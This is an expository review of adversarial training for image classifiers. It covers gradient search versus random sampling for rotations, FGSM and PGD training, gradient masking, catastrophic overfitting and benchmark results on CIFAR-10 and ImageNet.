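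### Why gradient search made the networks look robust

For pixel perturbations, random sampling finds almost nothing and gradient search works very well. With rotations and shifts it is the other way round. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on the angle and the two shifts for 200 steps from a random start, and compared it with cheaper attacks on the augmented networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, augmented |
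| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.02% | 65.96% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 85.92% | 66.05% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 79.92% | 50.62% |
| Grid of 775 | 58.92% | 32.90% |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. A tester who relied on gradient search would have reported about 86% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose true figure is at most 59%. On ImageNet, accuracy under gradient search was slightly higher than on unaltered images, so the same tester would have concluded that the network was not vulnerable to rotations.

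The shape of the loss makes gradient search unreliable for rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low local maxima where the search gets stuck. On MNIST they saw fewer of these peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient barely indicates which way to move. The angles that fool a network also fall in separate ranges, so a search can stop between two of them. Earlier experiments in pixel space had found that searches from different starting points reach peaks with similar losses, so it matters less which peak a search ends on. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that poor peaks are harder to escape when the search has only three dimensions, one for the angle and two for the shift.

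This problem persists in current systems. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a landing aid in which a neural network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. Gradient search did no better than random sampling over camera rotations, and it did worse when they added contrast changes. In one test with 100 images, gradient search found a median position error that levelled off at around 500 metres. A global search, which divides the range of transformations into boxes and keeps splitting the ones that could still contain the worst case, found a median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

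### Penalising inconsistent answers

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated the comparison in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, with the same limits on rotation and shift and the same grid of 775 transformations, and averaged the results over five training runs. The gap on CIFAR-10 was somewhat larger, with augmentation reaching 58.29% and worst-of-10 reaching 71.17%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the figures were 28.53% and 38.21%.

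They then changed the loss. Let $p(x)$ be the network's class probabilities for the original image and $p(x')$ those for a transformed copy. Yang and colleagues minimised

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,D\big(p(x'),\,p(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The copy $x'$ can be a single random draw, or the one among ten draws with the largest divergence. The grid accuracies below include SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

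| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | 58.29% | 82.60% |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17% | 90.35% |
| Random draw with penalty | 73.22% | 90.92% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 77.47% | 92.71% |

Random draws with the penalty did better than the search without it, and required much less computation. This qualifies the first experiment, since a developer who had seen only Engstrom and colleagues' results might have concluded that the search was indispensable. The search still helps when combined with the penalty, but on CIFAR-10 its advantage shrinks from about 13 points to 4. One plausible explanation is that the penalty lets the network learn from nearly every draw, including those it already classifies correctly, on which the ordinary loss is close to zero. The comparison slightly favours the penalised networks, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its accuracy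 on the test grid, although the penalty helped over a wide range of values. *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) similarly found that worst-case augmentation combined with a consistency penalty generally worked best.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why random draws can do so well here. The theorem assumes that a transformation never changes the correct label, that every transformation in the set occurs in the data, and that the network can represent any function that ignores the transformations. With unlimited data, every network that minimizes the average loss then gives the same answer for all transformations of an image, so it also minimizes the worst-case loss. Real training stops far short of this limit. Their CIFAR-10 runs used 80,000 steps of 64 images, or about 100 draws for each training image.

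Using twenty draws instead of ten raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 77.34% to 77.52% under one version of the penalty and from 75.90% to 76.78% under another, and training took about three times as long. A finer test grid, with 7,500 transformations, lowered the score of one worst-of-10 network from 70.35% to 68.28%, so the usual grid also misses some failures.

Gradient search was useful in training, even though it was a very poor test. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against five gradient steps without a penalty, and it reached 69.74% on the grid, close to the worst-of-10 result, and 89.87% when tested with gradient search. Adding a penalty raised the grid result to 78.93%, slightly better than any of the worst-of-10 versions. This makes sense because training benefits from any perturbation with a higher loss than a typical random draw, while a test has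 to find the failures that remain.

### Comparisons on newer models

Both experiments used convolutional networks that are small and old by today's standards. The closest later comparison concerns camera viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) used 1,000 synthetic 3D objects from 100 ImageNet categories and a threat set defined by six camera parameters. On views from a search for bad viewpoints, ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, scored 29.10% with ordinary training, 67.34% after training on random viewpoints and 83.13% after training against the search. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 8.98%, 33.52% and 59.61% with the same three kinds of training. On ordinary images, all versions of each network scored within about 0.4 percentage points of each other.

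This experiment isolates the difference between the two training methods less well than the one with ten draws, because the search optimises a whole distribution of viewpoints instead of choosing among random ones. The best-scoring networks were also trained against the same search used to test them. They kept their lead under an older search method, though, with ViT-B/16 scoring 82.81% when trained against the newer search and 62.03% when trained on random viewpoints.

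Training on the worst case can lower accuracy on other inputs. *Training or Architecture?*, a 2021 study of rotations, found that adversarial training improved worst-case accuracy but clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered and randomly rotated images, compared with augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues saw no such drop. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) objects that choosing augmentations by loss gives less varied training data than choosing them uniformly at random. The viewpoint experiment addressed this by rewarding variety in its search, so that the search would cover many bad viewpoints.

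Two other recent papers each cover part of the question. *ActiveAugment* (2026) chooses augmentations under which the current model is fragile, and reports better average scores than random choice on MNIST with a ResNet-18 network, mainly when there is little labelled data. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) measures the worst case for XCiT-Small, a transformer that classifies 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly. A random shift by whole pixels changed its prediction on 8.6% of images, and the worst of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction lowered its accuracy to 70.9%. Redesigning the network so that shifts hardly affect its output raised worst-case accuracy to 81.3% without any search during training. The redesigned network took 487 hours to train instead of 69, about seven times as long, so it needed no less training time than a worst-of-10 search would have.

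## Why did image classifiers trained on one known attack fail?

Ten random guesses were enough to improve training on rotations and shifts, but developers need gradients to search for pixel perturbations, and the method that takes the least compute is a single FGSM step. From 2014 on, researchers trained networks on FGSM examples. These networks resisted FGSM well, sometimes almost perfectly, but a search with a few more gradient steps still fooled them on nearly every image.

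### Early results with FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues split the training loss evenly between original images and FGSM examples. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.25$, this cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. FGSM training also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. These were good reasons to prefer FGSM training to random augmentation, but the tests used only the same attack as the training.

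Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the idea to ImageNet. They trained mainly on a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class the network considers least likely. When this attack changed each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, their network still classified 74.5% of images correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. It lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images. But when they repeated the attack in several small steps, its accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network. When they repeated FGSM steps instead, their network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 26.4%.

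Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness, but they thought it might matter less if the attacker had no access to the network. Such an attacker has to compute perturbations on another network and hope that they transfer to the target. The multi-step attacks that the researchers' training failed to stop transferred less often than FGSM. Of the multi-step examples aimed at the least likely class that fooled one ordinary network, only 13% fooled a second one trained separately, compared with 56% of FGSM examples.

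Mądry and colleagues then compared FGSM training with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$, using a small network and one ten times as wide:

| Training | Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Small | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Small | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

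Networks trained on FGSM had near-perfect accuracy against FGSM but no robustness to PGD, whereas networks trained on PGD had 43.7% and 45.8% accuracy against PGD. This failure was not visible in the training loss. The wide network's average loss on its FGSM training examples was about 0.0056. If FGSM had found the worst perturbation in the threat set for each image, at most 0.8% of the training images could have been successfully attacked.

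### The perturbation gives away the label

Both FGSM-trained networks in the table classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack does any harm. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network scored 76.6% on unaltered images and 88.7% on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon=8$. They called this label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies the version built without it.

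A two-class linear classifier with weights $w$ shows how this can happen. FGSM subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ from a positive image to lower its score, and adds the same pattern to a negative image to raise its score. A model that detects the pattern and its sign can therefore identify the correct class. The linear classifier can't do this because the pattern moves its score the wrong way, but a deep network can learn a separate response to the pattern, so that the attack helps it classify the image correctly.

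Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacks that don't use the true label. When they trained and tested with one such attack, the least-likely-class attack, label leaking disappeared, and accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on attacked ones. They found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images with the MNIST classifier from 2014, few enough for the effect to have gone unnoticed.

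Label leaking can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet network that scored 3.0% under the multi-step attack was trained on perturbations computed without the true labels. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones when the attack had no access to the true labels. A perturbation computed only from the image and the network can't add information about the correct answer, so the step must have been lowering the loss. The paper suggests that the slope of the loss reverses a short distance from the image, so a full step in the direction that initially raises the loss would end up lowering it.

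### Training weakens the attack itself

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can be robust, so that

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0,$$

or its loss surface can bend so sharply near each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to the rest of the threat set:

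$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The second case is gradient masking. FGSM training can't tell the two apart, because it only measures the loss at the point FGSM picks.

Tramèr and colleagues found the second case in the ImageNet network from 2016. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the one-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack produced. On the trained network it produced only 7%, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the multi-step attack. The gradients near the images pointed the wrong way, but they were larger than before, so the loss had not become flat.

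Starting the attack with a small random step was enough to get around this. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget on a random move and the other half on one gradient step from the new position. At $\varepsilon=16$, this raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a gradient first step did.

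Perturbations computed on a different network also caused more errors than those computed on the trained network itself. One-step examples from Inception v4 caused an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than direct examples did. Mądry and colleagues measured a larger gap on CIFAR-10. Their wide FGSM-trained network correctly classified 95.1% of the FGSM examples computed on itself, but only 53.7% of those computed on an ordinary network of the same design. An attacker with full access can always use perturbations from another network, so such a gap means that the direct attack is missing errors that exist. Goodfellow and colleagues' results from 2014 already included a small gap of this kind, with error rates of 19.6% on examples from another network and 17.9% on direct ones.

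Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbations on an undefended network to see whether the training had weakened them or had only taught the network to withstand them. Examples from the trained Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 31.1% of cases, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3, so the perturbations themselves had become weaker. Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained on the new attack withstood it more than 90% of the time but was only 18.0% accurate against PGD.

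### The network fits a predictable pattern

Mądry and colleagues gave a third explanation, that FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. Their transfer tests offer some support. The wide FGSM-trained network scored 92.2% on FGSM examples from a separately trained copy of itself and 93.6% on those from the small FGSM-trained network, compared with 90.3% on unaltered images. Misleading gradients in the wide network can't explain these scores, because the perturbations came from other networks. The wide network had apparently learned a pattern that FGSM produces on any network trained this way.

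Mądry and colleagues also computed PGD examples on a separately trained copy of the wide network, and the original classified 0.0% of them correctly. An attacker who knows how the developers trained a network could therefore train a copy and use it to compute examples that fool the original. This removes much of the protection that Kurakin and colleagues had hoped to get from the poor transfer of multi-step attacks.

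### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

A network trained on FGSM examples can weaken the attack it trains on because the attack depends on the network's own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. In each batch, the developer replaces half of the images with one-step examples computed on either the current network or one of the fixed ones. The perturbations from the fixed networks form a fixed attack set that the developer can compute once, before training, and the network being trained cannot affect how strong they are.

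Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet at $\varepsilon=16$. The last column below gives the highest error rate over 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training.

| Network and training | Error, unaltered | Error, direct one-step attack | Error, worst transferred attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
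| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training clearly helped against transferred attacks. It did slightly worse against the direct one-step attack, because fewer of its training examples came from that attack. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 training lowered the worst transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mostly from generating attacks independently of the network being trained, and only a little from the variety of attacks.

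The ensemble-trained networks did about as badly against direct multi-step attacks as the 2016 network, which had classified 1.5% of images correctly under the strongest multi-step attack at $\varepsilon=16$. Tramèr and colleagues had aimed to defend against attackers without access to the network, and their theorem covers only such attackers. The theorem limits the error on a future transferred attack if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. They acknowledge that an attacker who can query the network and see its confidence in each answer could estimate the gradients and attack it directly.

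Tramèr and colleagues' network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which teams attacked each other's defences without being able to query them. On an easy set of images, it classified 97.9% correctly when they were unaltered and averaged 95.3% under attack. A different defence won the final with the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy altered each image at random before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network. It classified at least 53.6% of images correctly under every submitted attack, including some aimed directly at that network, whose parameters were public by then.

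### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training is attractive because it costs so much less than PGD training, and researchers returned to it in 2020. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, started each FGSM step from a random point in the threat set instead of from the original image. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon=8$ with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD |
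| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but PGD was 4.6 points ahead when both methods used the same modern training schedule.

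The second row shows that plain FGSM training does produce robustness for a while. Wong and colleagues named the sudden loss of this robustness catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only against FGSM would have seen a large improvement. Until then, FGSM had searched almost as well as PGD, and the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

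The random start mostly delays the collapse. In one experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM training works from 6 to 9, but that accuracy under PGD was again 0% at $\varepsilon=10$.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested why a random start helps. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, so its perturbations always lie at the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by adding variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with 10-step PGD but moved each final perturbation to a corner. It scored 50.64%, against 50.48% for unmodified PGD training, so corner perturbations are good training examples if a multi-step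 search chooses the corner. This result also counts against the simplest version of the restricted-set explanation.

They argue that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter, about 7 levels per colour value on average instead of 8, because a straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. In their tests, which all used early stopping, FGSM without a random start scored 45.35% with a step of 7 and 36.35% with a full step of 8. FGSM with a random start scored 45.60%.

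*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead credits the ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiment, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered from several collapses and ended up robust, while a network trained with a random start but no switch to PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

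Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy targets the curvature that makes FGSM fail. They measure how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the threat set around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the threat set, and it falls sharply when the network collapses. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that keeps the alignment high. It prevented the collapse even at larger $\varepsilon$, with robustness close to that of 10-step PGD training. Other researchers have tried larger random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations, according to *SORA* (2026).

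Researchers still disagree about why training moves into this state. The developer holds the perturbations fixed during each update, so the update doesn't directly reward changes that would weaken the next attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the inner search starts to produce a few examples with a lower loss than the original images, and that penalising these examples prevents the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. This finding comes from comparing the network before and after the collapse, so it doesn't show whether the missing features caused the collapse or resulted from it.

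Two papers from 2026 offer further explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network give a set answer whatever else is in the image. This is close to the explanation Kurakin and colleagues gave for label leaking ten years earlier. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to the network's parameters drifting in a direction that the training loss doesn't reflect. In its example, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and nothing in the training logs consistently predicted the drop. Both explanations could be right, since the first describes what the network learns and the second describes how its parameters reach that state.

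### How many defences relied on masked gradients?

Gradient masking was also common in defences that did not use FGSM training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of these defences had claimed, without mathematical proof, that they were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

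Some of the seven defences put a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, in front of the network. Athalye and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the attack. Other defences altered each image at random, so the gradient was different each time. For those, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Once the attack had usable gradients, ordinary gradient search found images that the networks misclassified.

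They also listed signs that a model's gradients are probably misleading: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, perturbations made using another model beat those made using the model itself, or random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses. FGSM-trained networks clearly show the second sign.

The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and the cascade method, both used adversarial training. The cascade method trains on one-step examples computed on the current network and multi-step examples computed on an already defended one. It kept much less accuracy under attack than PGD training. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cited a wider re-evaluation of published defences in which PGD training again did best, except for methods that added unlabelled training data.

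## How far does the robustness gained by searching reach?

PGD training did best in those re-evaluations, so it is the fairest test of what training on a search can achieve. At each training step on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues run their seven-step search on every image in the batch, then adjust the network to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each search step moves every colour value by 2 levels, so in seven steps a value can move at most 14 levels, not quite enough to cross the 16 between its two limits. But the search starts from a new random point each time an image comes up again.

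### Why train on the worst example found?

The developer wants to lower the worst-case loss, $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, but each update lowers the loss at one fixed perturbation. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the two amount to the same thing. If the loss changes smoothly with $\theta$ and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ is the worst, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

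The loss over the threat set is like a mountain range whose shape depends on $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ raises or lowers the ground and moves the highest summit slightly sideways. The ground near a summit is almost flat, so the sideways move hardly affects the summit's height. The rise or fall of the ground at the old summit is therefore enough to predict the new height.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss has kinks because some common components change slope abruptly, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. Mądry and colleagues don't expect the kinks to cause problems, since training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds local peaks, which may not be the highest. They therefore apply the theorem only to a part of the threat set in which the local peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss in that part, but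 not necessarily elsewhere.

Training on one worst perturbation can also raise the worst-case loss when several perturbations are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that such training lowers the worst-case loss even then, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample. To illustrate the problem, suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and an input has two perturbations, with losses $1+a+2b$ and $1+a-2b$. At $a=b=0$ both losses are 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first perturbation moves $a$ to −0.1 and $b$ to −0.2. That lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.3. A smaller step reduces the increase but doesn't prevent it. Averaging the two gradients gives a step that changes only $a$ and lowers both losses to 0.9.

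*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others. Latorre et al. therefore combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their method was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on. But PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, and they say that current theory can't explain why. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a provably robust solution exists.

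### Does the search find the worst perturbations?

Since the theory doesn't settle whether PGD training works, the case for it is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The searches ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the threat set, but the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist, but these would be hard to find with gradients.

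Their MNIST network, trained at $\varepsilon=0.3$, kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Its accuracy under a single run of 40 steps was 93.2%, so the extra searching found errors on almost 4% more of the images. When an image is close to the decision boundary, attack runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they cause an error. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$, their wide network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

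Later attacks tested these 2017 results more severely. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attributed many overstated claims of robustness to poorly tuned attacks and masked gradients. They introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and does not rely on gradients alone. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss, and another uses a loss based on differences between class scores.

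The second loss helps because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, even when another perturbation does. Suppose one perturbation gives the right class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each. The network is still correct, and the loss is 0.92. Another gives the right class 45% and a wrong class 50%. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would pick the first perturbation and miss the error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes giving the attacker and defender different objectives.

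AutoAttack confirmed most of the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, listed their CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% in late 2020, less than two percentage points below the original figure. On the same list, three other published defences scored between 0.00% and 0.28%. Robey also found that a 30-step search with a single start gives almost the same results as AutoAttack, which uses 100 steps and five restarts. So for small pixel changes, gradient search seems to find most of what current attacks can find. *RobustBench* still asks for attacks adapted to individual models, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it may be overestimating robustness.

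### Robust accuracy since 2017

By late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had reached 65.87% accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 73.71% with a larger network and 300 million generated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a leaderboard best of 75.28%, for a model with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker who can read this model's parameters can therefore fool it on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images.

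The last gain came from altering trained networks. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the record network and added a step before each activation function to replace values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could use but barely affects ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, at half the $\varepsilon$, the same change raised the best robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%. The step passes on no gradient for the values it replaces, so these gains depend more than earlier ones on how well the attacks handle missing gradients.

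Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted values, two of which depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E'$ remains. From this they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To reach human performance, they estimate that a developer would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, and a better algorithm could change it.

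They also showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images is also about 90%, because roughly one perturbed image in ten no longer looks like its original label. If that estimate is right, the best networks are about 15 points below the highest achievable accuracy, which is about 90% rather than 100%.

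Attackers without access to the model do much worse. Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 64.2% of PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy of it and 86.0% of those computed on an ordinary network. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested such attacks on recent ImageNet defences. The attackers succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence, even when they computed their perturbations with help from another robust network.

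### Attacks outside the threat set

All these figures hold for one size and one type of perturbation. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply when $\varepsilon$ went slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Larger perturbations are also much harder to withstand on CIFAR-10. For small networks trained with PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8$, 33.30% at 12, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32. Random guessing would give 10%.

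The sharp drop on MNIST probably has to do with how the network resists attacks. Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which outputs a copy of the digit with pixel values below a threshold set to zero. These filters remove small changes to dark pixels but let through changes large enough to cross the threshold. The network had thus learned a defence suited to this threat set. When the researchers built similar filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded on every test image.

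A threshold on pixel values does little against rotations and shifts, which move whole strokes. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained with PGD on the $\ell_\infty$ ball against the same rotations and shifts as their other networks:

| Data | Training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Gradient search | Grid of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
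| | PGD on pixels | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| | PGD on pixels | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, pixel training made the network far more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and nearly all of the added vulnerability was to shifts. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests with shifts alone, grid accuracy was 34.13% for the PGD-trained network and 89.80% for the ordinary one, while rotations alone gave about 71% for both. On CIFAR-10, pixel training helped slightly against the full grid of rotations and shifts, but accuracy was still only 6.02%. When an attacker combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

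Even threat sets made only of pixel changes can differ greatly. The $\ell_2$ ball limits the length of the whole perturbation vector. On CIFAR-10, researchers often use a limit of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, which is enough to change a single value by 128 levels. The $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\varepsilon=8$ allows a change of only 8 levels per value, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, for a total length of up to 1.74. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

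A third kind of attacker changes only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tried such an attack on existing robust ImageNet models, and two of them kept 16.9% and 14.5% accuracy. The second model had kept 34.0% under an older attack of the same kind, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on how the attacker searched.

An obvious remedy is to train on several types of perturbation. The worst case over two threat sets is the larger of the two separate worst cases:

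$$\max_{\delta\in S_1\cup S_2}L=\max\Big(\max_{\delta\in S_1}L,\;\max_{\delta\in S_2}L\Big).$$

A developer can therefore search each set in turn and train on the worst result. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh tried this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). None of their networks trained on several types of perturbation was as robust to each type as a network trained on that type alone. They also proved that some trade-off between types is unavoidable for a simple model of the data. On MNIST, gradient masking during training limited accuracy under the combined attacks to about 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that, in practice, adversarial training gives good robustness only against the type of perturbation used in training.

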